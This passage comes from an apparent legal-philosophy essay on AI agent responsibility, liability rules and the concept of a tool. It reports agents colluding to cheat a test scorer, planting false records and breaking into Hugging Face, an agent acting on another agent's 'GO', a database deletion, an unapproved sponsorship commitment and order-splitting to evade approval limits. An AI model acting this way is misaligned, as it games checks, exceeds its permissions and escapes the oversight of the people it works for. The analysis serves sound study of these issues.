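About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work of fooling the test's automatic scorer, and some acted as coordinators who assigned tasks to others. On 11 July, agents began breaking into Hugging Face, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR estimates that roughly 95% of those ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

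Impossible tasks partly explain the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents had no good way to give up, and the ones that caused most of the trouble were set to use exceptionally high reasoning effort.

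The research paper about ExploitGym also misled some agents. Many agents had worked out the answers to their tasks by cheating, but some had read the paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the answers were enough. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. On either account, breaking into Hugging Face's systems could not have improved their scores.

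The other agents had the most influence once the attack had started. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. These agents had already spent hours on a board devoted largely to cheating, so the figure does not show how a typical agent would behave. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because its task did not include attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

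Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest of the group. Around 7% of the records METR studied contained false entries that agents had inserted, mostly as small tests of a way to deceive the scorer. METR found no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

The developer's training had made much of this behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to probe computer systems and to communicate without permission became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It had trained some models to work in teams and believes the unauthorised communication developed from this. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, so the tendency to cooperate was not new in July. The specific project of attacking Hugging Face arose at runtime. Nobody at OpenAI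 had trained a model to do this, and no agent could have planned the attack before it found the others.

In a later test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym tasks could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. This suggests that an agent can be dangerous in one setting and fairly safe in another without any change to its model. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which made the difference. "Could fall" may also describe the best case, and without the starting rate one cannot tell how much risk remains.

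METR's account covers only seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on beforehand. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though METR says it noted in the report any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The records were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and METR found that they made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The basic facts are fairly secure because OpenAI's own report agrees with them, but METR's descriptions of what the agents it investigated were thinking deserve more caution.

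### Old failures and new ones

Most of these cases are familiar kinds of failure in new settings. Human buyers also split orders to get round approval limits, and auditors know to look for it. Human negotiators also invent budget limits. An employee with too much access can destroy something valuable while trying to help, and the same thing happened at PocketOS, only faster.

Anthropic puts its own incidents in the same category. In each one, a single agent pursued the task it had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt by the agent to hide its actions. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same behaviour, as when one of its models justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. The consequences of the later incidents were much worse because the targets were real.

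Cheating on a test isn't new either. OpenAI recalls a program from about a decade ago that was supposed to win a boat race but instead went in circles, repeatedly collecting the same points. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went much further, but many of them also started out trying to get a good score without doing the task.

The way those agents formed a group is the best candidate for a new kind of behaviour. They had separate tasks and nobody had put them in contact, yet they took on each other's goals and sometimes gave up their own chance of success. METR believes that together they achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. One could object that OpenAI had trained models to cooperate, so the agents were using an existing skill where it did not belong. They also ignored each other's requests and got in each other's way, so the group was less united than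 words like "swarm" suggest.

The objection explains why the agents could cooperate, but not what they cooperated on. In the other cases, an agent's own task, what it had read and what it could do mostly explain its conduct. These factors are not enough to explain the conduct of the agent that hesitated before attacking Hugging Face, because it went ahead on the word of another agent that had no authority over it.

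## Does runtime-emergent behaviour break the distinction?

Several writers argue that software whose behaviour takes shape at runtime no longer counts as a tool. They disagree about whether the problem is that nobody controls it, that nobody can foresee what it will do, that its results cannot be traced back to people, or that there is no single identifiable thing for somebody to use. Some of these arguments, if they work, show that the concept of a tool does not apply to such systems. Others show only that it is hard to prove who did what with one, which better records might solve.

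### Nobody had control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that name, about machines that learn as they operate. One of its examples is a lift whose control program adapts to the traffic in a building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. In outline:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to choose differently.
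2. Nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, so nobody has that kind of control.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So for some of what such machines do, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society must either give these machines up, which is unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The claim about prediction has become easier to defend since 2004. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain that developers reward or correct a model's answers to many examples and hope the model generalises as they intended. They compare this to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors, which may teach it only that the living room is off limits. An AI agent's goals also depend on its deployment context, which no single person fully knows.

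People can control a system whose behaviour they can't fully predict, because control depends on how they set it up as well as on how predictable it is. Someone walking a dog on a lead cannot predict where it will pull, but still controls where it goes. If the firm's managers had to approve every order, the firm would control what it bought, however odd the purchasing assistant's proposals were.

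In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm even though they do not choose its targets, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. An officer who sends soldiers into a village does not choose each shot, but could have prevented them all by giving a different order.

One can object that the firm could prevent every order without controlling whether the assistant split one. But the firm also controlled the design of its ordering system, which could have added up each week's orders to a supplier. Somebody chose or accepted a design that did not, so the firm is responsible for leaving a way round its own rule. This is a lesser charge than evading the rule on purpose.

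Sven Nyholm accepts that some machines are agents of a limited kind but denies that this creates a responsibility gap. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Nyholm argues that a self-driving car acts together with people, who set its goals, supervise it and can change how it works, and that these people should therefore be held responsible. Nyholm cites companies' updates to their cars after early crashes as evidence of who is in charge.

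In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the database in nine seconds, so it hardly seems to have been supervised. Nyholm's account can still apply if supervision includes what people do between runs, such as Railway's decision afterwards to make all deletions reversible. It fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face less well, because for several days nobody who could have stopped them understood what they were doing together. In that case, the account identifies who should have been supervising them, which may be enough for negligence.

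Daniel Tigard rejects the conclusion more directly in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He points out that holding someone responsible can mean criticising their character, demanding an explanation or imposing consequences, among other things. Even if nobody deserves blame, people can still demand answers and changes, and some of these practices could extend to machines. An obvious reply is that Matthias was worried about having no one to blame, and these other practices do not change that. The PocketOS case also suggests a limit to extending them to machines. Crane demanded and received an explanation from the agent, but it is doubtful that this held anything responsible.

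Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would be bad. The first question is hard to answer. A firm that knows its software is unpredictable and uses it recklessly is to blame for the risk. If the risk was reasonable, there may be nobody to blame, but the same is true when a careful driver's brakes fail without warning. Königs considers two reasons to worry about gaps, that they would have harmful consequences and that they would violate the ethics of war, and finds neither convincing.

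Matthias applied the argument to legal liability as well as to blame, but the first premise is false for legal liability. Employers, animal keepers and manufacturers sometimes have to pay for harm they could not have controlled at the time. The premise is much more plausible for serious crimes, where a conviction implies that the person did something blameworthy.

Having few people to blame can also lead courts to blame the wrong person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine they barely controlled. Their example is *People v. Riad*, in which a driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot switched on. The example is unclear because Autopilot is a driver-assistance system and the driver was supposed to be watching the road.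 A stronger example would be an employee whose job is to approve an agent's actions but who has only two seconds to review each one.

### Nobody could have foreseen it

Lawyers usually put the problem in terms of foreseeability. Curtis Karnow argued in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996) that courts would struggle to find a legal cause of harm when programs interact across networks in ways that nobody can anticipate. Ryan Calo returned to the problem in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), which describes useful behaviour that nobody programmed as "emergent". Calo prefers this word to "autonomous", and warned that emergent behaviour might leave victims without a perpetrator. Extended to the concept of a tool, the argument would be:

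1. People are liable in negligence only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable.
2. Systems that find their own solutions will sometimes cause harm that nobody could have foreseen.
3. So some victims will have nobody to sue.
4. If nobody has to answer for a thing's effects, it is not a tool.

The first premise is true only in a loose sense. In English law and many related systems, the *kind* of harm must be foreseeable, but its extent and the exact way it comes about need not be.

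In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding set the oil alight. On the evidence, a reasonable person would have expected the oil to dirty the wharf but not to burn on water. The company that ran the ship therefore did not have to pay for the fire.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended on an Edinburgh street, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because leaving lamps near children creates an obvious risk of burns, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

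*Doughty v Turner* (1964) is hard to reconcile with this. A cover slid into a vat of hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the chemical reaction that caused the eruption was unforeseeable, even though a splash was foreseeable and would also have caused burns.

The outcome therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. If the court describes the visitor's gas injury as "injury from chemicals that nobody checked", it was foreseeable as soon as the firm let software buy chemicals. It may not have been foreseeable if the court describes it as "injury from this detergent mixed with this bleach". *Hughes* supports the broad description, which makes most of the harm that AI agents have done so far look foreseeable. For example, people knew that programs could delete data before any agent did so by mistake.

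Calo acknowledges this rule but replies that emergent behaviour may produce harm of an unforeseeable kind. In a later article, *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018), Calo imagines a hybrid car that experiments with ways to save fuel. The car runs more efficiently when it starts the day with a full battery, so it learns to run its engine in the garage overnight. The fumes kill the household, a kind of harm the designers had not considered because they were thinking about crashes.

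The example supports Calo's argument less than it first appears to. People already know that running an engine in a closed garage can kill. The designers did not foresee that the car might do this by itself, which seems closer to the unexpected explosion in *Hughes* than to the burning oil in *The Wagon Mound*. A new kind of harm would have to be one that people did not already know how to cause, and such harms are probably rarer than familiar harms that come about in a surprising way.

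Foreseeability also changes over time. Before July 2025, a company might have said it had no reason to expect a coding agent to ignore an order and delete a live database. That excuse became weaker after the Replit case made the news, and weaker still after PocketOS. Each well-known incident makes it easier for later victims to show that the harm was foreseeable, but it does not help the first victim.

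Mukherjee and Chang expect the gap to keep reopening. They say the law can cope as long as either the user controls what a system produces or its maker can foresee what it will do, but that AI agents weaken both control and foresight. A system for drafting contracts might come to make financial forecasts through repeated use, leaving its maker without a fixed purpose to test. But product law already expects makers to anticipate some unintended uses. A company that advertises an assistant for any office task should expect customers to ask it for forecasts.

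Herbosch thinks much of this debate suffers from "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a new technology needs new law. He first works out which liability rules would bring the greatest economic and social benefit, then compares them with existing law. He concludes that AI mostly resembles ordinary products, and that its special difficulties arise mainly when a system is highly complex or when it benefits people other than those who would pay for its mistakes, in which case heavy liability could discourage useful products. He proposes specific amendments for these situations and would leave the rest of tort law unchanged.

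Herbosch's doubts about giving AI agents legal personality rest partly on the premise that these agents are quite limited and must constantly consult people. Arbel and colleagues reply that this premise "already feels dated". Their reply is a weaker objection to keeping tort law, because the rule in *Hughes* does not depend on how often a system asks for help.

The last premise fails even if some harm is wholly unforeseeable. Suppose the head of a hammer flies off because of a flaw that no inspection could have revealed. The injured person may be unable to show that anyone was careless, but the hammer is still a tool.

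### Nobody can trace it

Mukherjee and Chang's main argument is about where results come from. They say that modern AI systems have "fluid agency", which means that their behaviour is stochastic (partly random), dynamic (each response depends on the earlier exchanges with the user) and adaptive (they pick up the user's preferences without instructions). For example, a legal scholar who keeps asking a research agent about comparative constitutional law may find that it has started to include foreign cases unprompted. It is hard to say whether including them was the scholar's idea or the system's. In outline:

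1. The law of authorship, invention and liability assumes that one can trace a result to a person.
2. When human and machine repeatedly influence each other, it becomes practically impossible to say which elements came from which. Mukherjee and Chang call this "unmappability".
3. So legal rules that depend on tracing break down, and the law needs rules that do not.

Mukherjee and Chang contrast these systems with an older image generator, whose pictures vary but whose action is perfectly predictable because it always makes a picture. This contrast depends on how one describes the action, since one could equally say that a research agent always writes a report. Their legal evidence also comes partly from image generators. They cite a case in which the US Copyright Office refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a prize-winning image that took 624 rounds of prompts, because the human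 and machine contributions were "inextricably merged". So the difficulty is older than AI agents, although long tasks and stored memory probably make it worse.

A natural answer to the second premise is to keep logs. An AI agent's software already records its instructions, the documents it reads, its notes and each command it gives. Mukherjee and Chang have three objections:

- Logs record what goes into and comes out of a model, but not how the model turns one into the other. This is true, but courts cannot see into a human buyer's brain either. They rely on what the buyer read, said and did, and logs provide more of that than most employees leave behind.
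- Later revisions can overwrite or obscure earlier ones. That is a reason to store every version, which is usually possible with text. The practical danger is that a company will delete the records or never keep them.
- Even a perfect log would not show where an idea came from. This objection is the strongest, and reruns of the system answer only part of it.

An invented experiment on the split orders shows what reruns can and cannot do. Suppose the assistant split the £27,000 order partly because an employee had recorded that approvals were slow, and partly because of its own note that small orders went out the same day. The firm reruns the situation 100 times under each of four conditions:

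| What the assistant can read | Runs in which it splits the order |
|---|---|
| Both the employee's record and its own note | 80 |
| Only the employee's record | 10 |
| Only its own note | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

The two texts together account for 70 extra splits, and removing either one prevents all 70. The effect cannot sensibly be divided into 60% from the human and 40% from the machine. Mukherjee and Chang are right that some contributions are inseparable, and better logs would not change that. But the reruns show that each text made a difference. A fire likewise needs both a spark and fuel, and both are identifiable causes.

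Whether this matters depends on the legal question. United States copyright law protects only what a human created, so the Copyright Office has to separate the human's contribution from the AI's. In its decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures, the Office protected Kristina Kashtanova's text and her arrangement of the pages, but not the pictures. Separating her contribution would have been harder if she and an AI agent had planned the pictures together over many conversations.

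Tort law seldom needs to separate a person's contribution from a machine's. If the assistant is a tool, its contribution counts as some person's, so it doesn't matter which part of the plan came from the employee and which from the software. A court may have to decide between the firm and the developer, but judges have long handled cases in which several people together cause one injury. In many legal systems, the victim can recover the whole loss from any one of them, and they can then dispute their shares among themselves. Those shares usually depend at least partly on how badly each behaved, so nobody needs to measure exactly how much of the harm each one caused.

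Mukherjee and Chang foresee an "enterprise responsibility gap", in which a company benefits from an AI agent but escapes liability because nobody can say where the agent's behaviour came from. They imagine a hiring agent that develops a bias, which might have come from its training data, its settings or its later adaptation. But they note that American discrimination law holds employers responsible for software that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if another company built it. Under such a rule, the applicant does not need to show where the bias came from. The gap therefore depends more on which legal rule applies than on the technology.

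Criminal law is different because guilt depends on a person's state of mind. If an employee mentions that a supplier uses weak passwords, and an AI agent then proposes to guess one, it matters a great deal whether the employee meant the remark as a hint. Logs could show that the employee read the plan and approved it. If the employee neither suggested the plan nor saw it, even a clear record of events would not identify a guilty person. This is the same problem of intent that arose under the hacking statute, and separating the contributions more precisely would not solve it.

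### Nobody can say which agent did it

To treat something as a tool, we have to know what it is and who was using it. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents make both difficult, and illustrate this with a story set in 2030. A man taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's AI service, and has several cheaper models examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. A record shows that something identifying itself as a version of the assistant approved the connection, but no company recognises it, and the cheaper models no longer exist.

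Their account suggests an argument against the concept of a tool:

1. A tool's effects count as the doing of whoever uses, supplies or controls it, so attribution requires identifying the tool.
2. "The agent" could be the model, one running copy, the configured system or a group that works together.
3. These answers point to different people.
4. No fact about the system makes one of them correct.
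5. So there is no definite answer to whose tool it was.

For the purchasing assistant, the candidates would be:

| What counts as the agent | Whose tool it appears to be | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer's | It serves many other firms at the same moment |
| One running copy | Whoever started it | It may last for minutes, and another copy may have started it |
| The configured system, with its instructions, memory and permissions | The firm's | The firm can change the model and keep everything else |
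| A group, such as the assistant and a supplier's sales agent | Several people's, or nobody's | Its members work for different people |

The fourth premise resembles the claim that agency is frame-dependent, and a similar reply is available. The law can choose a boundary that suits its purpose. For a contract, the configured system is a good choice, because the firm set it up and the supplier dealt with it. For a defect that appears in every firm's assistant, the model is a better choice. Similarly, it can be true both that a car hit a cyclist and that its brakes failed, and a court can use either description.

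The first premise is too strong as well. A beekeeper may be liable for a sting even if nobody knows which bee was responsible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, so California can identify the right company to sue without knowing whether there were 700 agents or one.

Counting the agents matters more when they have different owners, but courts have dealt with that problem before. In *Arneil v Paterson* (1931), two dogs with different owners attacked a flock of sheep together. The House of Lords held each owner liable for all the damage, so nobody had to work out which dog had killed which sheep.

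To use this solution, the victim still has to find the owners. This requires what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identification, which means connecting each AI system's actions to a person. They expect people to obstruct it, because anyone who uses AI agents has some reason not to want the agents traced to them. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing somebody's identity or setting up a shell company. Thin identification has failed in the story of the home network, because the unknown program presumably had a user but nobody can prove who it was.

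Arbel and colleagues think the law also needs "thick" identification, which divides AI systems into lasting units that each have coherent goals, because they expect the law will have to impose consequences on the systems themselves. If a supermarket employee committed murder, it would be absurd for the law to be able to punish only the supermarket, because the employee knew about the plan and could most easily have stopped it. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent will often be in the same position.

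The consequences would work only if they fell on the right unit. In one thought experiment, people blame Anna whenever she or her twin Betty does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat the twins as two agents. If each twin is content so long as one of them succeeds, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty carries on, so the law should treat them as one.

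By this standard, the OpenAI agents are hard to count. Some resemble the second pair of twins, because they gave up their own chance of passing the test to help the rest. Others refused to join in or tried to stop the copying of private data. The number of units would depend on how far the agents' goals overlapped, and that overlap changed over a few days.

The same uncertainty affects existing policies. Arbel and colleagues point out that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because a model might otherwise resist being shut down. That promise would reassure a system that cares about the survival of its weights, but not one that cares about finishing a particular conversation.

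The case for thick identification depends on whether AI agents respond to legal incentives in the right way. Arbel and colleagues say agents already take costs and obstacles into account. In their online simulation, language models adjust their choices when legal penalties change. The simulation supports the claim that telling an agent about a penalty can change what it does. It is weaker evidence that taking something from the agent afterwards would deter it, since a present-day agent may not remember the loss or own anything to lose.

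Arbel and colleagues also reject the view that such systems are "mere tools". An agent that plans a poetry reading picks the venue, draws up the guest list and deals with clashing schedules. No human made those choices, so they think the simplest description is that the AI decided. That may well be the best explanation of what happened, but it doesn't settle to whom the decision should be attributed. When a human buyer picks a supplier, the firm is bound by the buyer's decision, and an AI's decision can count as the firm's in the same way.

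### "Rogue" agents and the companies behind them

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, thinks people should stop describing AI systems as if they had minds of their own. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, someone asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. According to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), he replied that he would continue to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and the idea that they break loose and have wills and desires. He said that in many such cases the audit trails show that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He thinks the man who "wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

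Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, understands Ferguson to mean that companies use such language to shield themselves from liability for outcomes they caused. This reading has considerable merit, because a statement that an agent "escaped" leaves out who built the enclosure, who chose the task and who was supposed to be watching. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, uses PocketOS as an example. The agent broke its written rules, but people had given it the access that made the deletion possible. On this view, people design and grant a system's autonomy.

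The view also has support across party lines. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor under President Biden, called earlier that month for enforcing existing laws against AI companies.

Ferguson's claim about the audit trails is less convincing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had instructions to exploit weaknesses in software, but only the weaknesses in their test. Nobody told them to hack Hugging Face, and nobody told the agent at PocketOS to delete a database. A hammer does not choose what it hits, so the comparison fits worst for the behaviour that causes most of the legal trouble.

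The case for holding the companies responsible doesn't depend on that claim. The way OpenAI set up its test supports a finding of carelessness whether or not the agents followed instructions. Ferguson would support the same conclusion better by asking who set the goal and granted the access.

This would also fit Ferguson's earlier position better. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa, he argued that the provider of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. When the behaviour emerges at runtime, there may be no such customer. The closest equivalent would be what the provider knew or should have known about its own system's tendencies, which is again a question of foreseeability.

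Calling a system a tool can also protect a company, as Perplexity's appeal showed. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee a few days after Ferguson spoke that AI agents do not act independently of their creators. But he reportedly added that the hacking laws, which require a person's intent, are poorly suited to holding anyone liable for what the agents do.

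Ferguson's remarks suggest what the FTC will look for, though they are not law. The agency has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies will in practice need records showing who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied.

### What perfect records would leave unsolved

We can separate problems of proof from problems with the concept by imagining a court that has complete records of every agent, including who started it, and can rerun events as often as it likes. This court could find the owner of the unknown program in the home network story and tell whether an employee's note had contributed to the split orders. So tracing and most of counting are problems of proof, except where the law rewards human creativity and has to isolate it. Foreseeability would still cause difficulty when the kind of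 harm was new, but the same is true of ordinary machines.

Lack of control does affect the concept of a tool. When someone swings a bat, the effects are that person's doing and are usually good evidence of what the person was trying to do. The firm's split orders can still count as the firm's doing, in the sense that Davidson's naval officer sank the *Bismarck*, but they are poor evidence of what anybody at the firm wanted or knew. The law can still use the category to decide who is bound or who pays, but it can no longer so readily infer what somebody was thinking from a tool's behaviour.

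Part of the counting problem would also remain. Suppose agents belonging to many different people meet and form a plan that none of their owners gave them. Perfect records would identify each agent's owner, and a court could make every owner pay, as in the case of the two dogs. But nobody was using the group, so the plan would come from many people's tools without anyone having used a tool to make it.

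## Proposals that allocate liability without deciding what the system is

Several lawyers and legislators have proposed liability rules that do not depend on whether an AI system is a tool or an agent. The rules specify whose conduct a court should examine, or who has to pay. They differ mainly in what the injured person must prove and how they divide the cost between developers and deployers.

### Objective standards

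The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose one such approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They worry that where liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using a program, because programs have no intentions. They would therefore judge the program's behaviour by objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone was thinking. A court can presume that an actor intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. Under each standard, the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program are responsible for what it does.

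In the case of the visitor injured by the gas, a court would ask whether a reasonably careful buyer would have read the detergent's safety sheet. If so, the firm would have to pay, as it would if a human buyer had been careless. The developer might share the cost if it could reasonably have reduced the risk.

One objection is that intention requirements often protect people. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Ayres and Balkin reply that this rule exists so that people are not afraid to discuss public affairs, and a program cannot be afraid. However, a company that fears liability might make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all. They answer that the law should require companies to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of false statements, not to prevent every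 one.

Presuming intentions is good enough for awarding damages, but it is much harder to defend in criminal law. If the purchasing assistant guessed a supplier's password, a court could presume that it intended to get in. Convicting a manager on that basis would punish the manager for a plan no human had made.

### Functional equivalence

Mukherjee and Chang think the debate has concentrated too much on two extremes, predictable tools and fully independent machines. A research agent falls between them because it chooses the means but not the ends. Its contribution is hard to separate from its user's, so they propose a principle of "functional equivalence". If reasonable record-keeping cannot show where a result came from, the law should treat human and AI contributions as equivalent when it allocates rights and responsibilities. They compare this to the rule that an electronic signature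 is as valid as one on paper, and say it does not imply that humans and machines are morally equal.

The principle has different effects in different fields:

- In copyright, the person who orchestrated the work owns it, and nobody has to separate the machine's sentences from the human's.
- In patent law, a person who directs the work and turns the idea into a working invention can be the inventor, even if an AI system supplied the crucial insight.
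- In tort, strict liability for enterprises, or strict or no-fault schemes for particular sectors, would replace the inquiry into who caused what.

Under enterprise liability, the injured visitor could recover damages from the firm without showing that anyone was careless. Under a no-fault scheme, the money might come from a fund that firms using AI pay into, much as employers in many countries pay for workplace injury insurance.

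Mukherjee and Chang criticise rival rules for requiring a test of whether human and machine contributions are separable, which they consider unworkable in practice. Their own principle seems to need a similar test, because it applies only when the origin of a result is indeterminate. The firm might produce logs that trace the choice of detergent to the developer's model, the developer might dispute them, and the court would again have to try to trace the cause. A legislature could avoid this by making the firm strictly liable whether or not the cause can be traced. But it would then have to justify the rule on the grounds that the firm profits from the assistant and can insure against accidents, which is a familiar argument for strict liability and has little to do with unmappability.

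### Responsibility by interaction

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, still asks who is at fault but looks for the answer in the exchanges between people and the system. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentions as parts of plans that people make and stick to. On Bratman's account, when two people act together, their plans interlock and each responds to what the other does. Yao does not think that AI systems share plans with anyone in this sense, but argues that they imitate it well enough for users to trust them as they would a partner, and that harm occurs when the system's plan and the user's diverge.

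Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. When a person controls each step, as with a calculator, the system is a pure tool and the usual rules on defective products apply. In collaborative planning, either the person sets a goal and the system works out how to reach it, or the system gives advice that the person carries out. In "autonomous drift", the system replaces the person's goal with another. A single incident can involve more than one kind, so a court should classify the step that did the harm. It would ask four questions about the system's logs:

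1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of sub-goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the system's declared capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the system take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or legally significant, without asking for confirmation?

In one of Yao's four cases, which the *New York Times* reported, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it contacted people connected to the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

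Heyneman had set a goal, and sponsorship was a means of achieving it, so this was collaborative planning rather than drift. The agent also made a large financial commitment without checking with him. Yao compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor. The client specifies the result, the contractor chooses the methods, and the client is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. If the agent lacked a spending cap or a confirmation step, responsibility would therefore fall mainly on whoever built or supplied it. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to make contracts.

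The comparison is weaker for the dispute with the organisers. Independent contractors with authority, such as auction houses, can bind their clients to contracts, so the contractor rule would not show that Heyneman owed nothing. If the software was his instrument, he might have had to pay the 24,000 francs. Yao's framework would then help decide whether he could recover the money from the agent's provider.

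Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard to define developers' duties. It requires the system to get confirmation before high-risk actions, show its sources and how certain it is, periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If logs are missing, the court may draw conclusions against whoever was responsible for them. The standard lets judges check whether a safeguard existed without having to evaluate the model's reasoning. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask permission for some technical operations, though not necessarily for steps that matter legally.

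By this standard, the firm would bear most of the cost of the purchasing assistant's conduct, because it built the assistant and let it sign a year-long contract without asking anyone. The visitor's case is harder, because an order for floor cleaner does not look like a high-risk action. The split orders are also a problem, because the firm did require confirmation for large orders and the assistant avoided that requirement by splitting them.

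These examples suggest that the standard works only if someone correctly predicts which actions will be dangerous. Yao replies that developers need only take proportionate precautions where a high risk is foreseeable. A firm could, for instance, require confirmation for all chemicals and for each supplier's weekly total. Yao also accepts that people may get used to clicking "yes" and that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

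Collaborative planning may also be hard to distinguish from drift. Judged by Yao's questions, the agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass their test were pursuing an authorised goal by unauthorised means. Those that gave up their own chance of passing to help the group seem to have had a new goal. OpenAI would be responsible in both cases because it was the developer and the user. If a customer had been running the agents, the customer's liability might have depended on this distinction.

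### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has already enacted a narrower rule, AB 316, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025 and which has been in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants keep their other defences, and can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

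If the visitor sued in California, AB 316 would bar the firm from arguing in its defence that the assistant chose the detergent on its own. The law would not determine who pays, because the visitor would still have to prove carelessness, a defect or some other ground for liability, and the firm could still argue that nobody could have expected the accident.

Under AB 316, a company can no longer defend itself by blaming the AI, but it can still argue that it could not have foreseen what the system would do. That argument requires evidence about what the company knew and which tests it ran, which blaming the AI would not, so the statute changes more than the wording of the defence, as a sceptic might describe it. AB 316 also prevents courts from treating an AI system's choice as an intervening act that, by itself, breaks the chain of causation.

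### Two federal proposals

The Trump administration also favours using liability to keep AI safe, but through existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think this would work better than new rules. But there are few precedents for deciding who pays or how careful developers must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

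Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the hacking statute. Hawley proposed this at a hearing on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his stance put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The next day, he and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as already introduced. It is not law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

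The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to create criminal and civil liability for two groups, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*:

- Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
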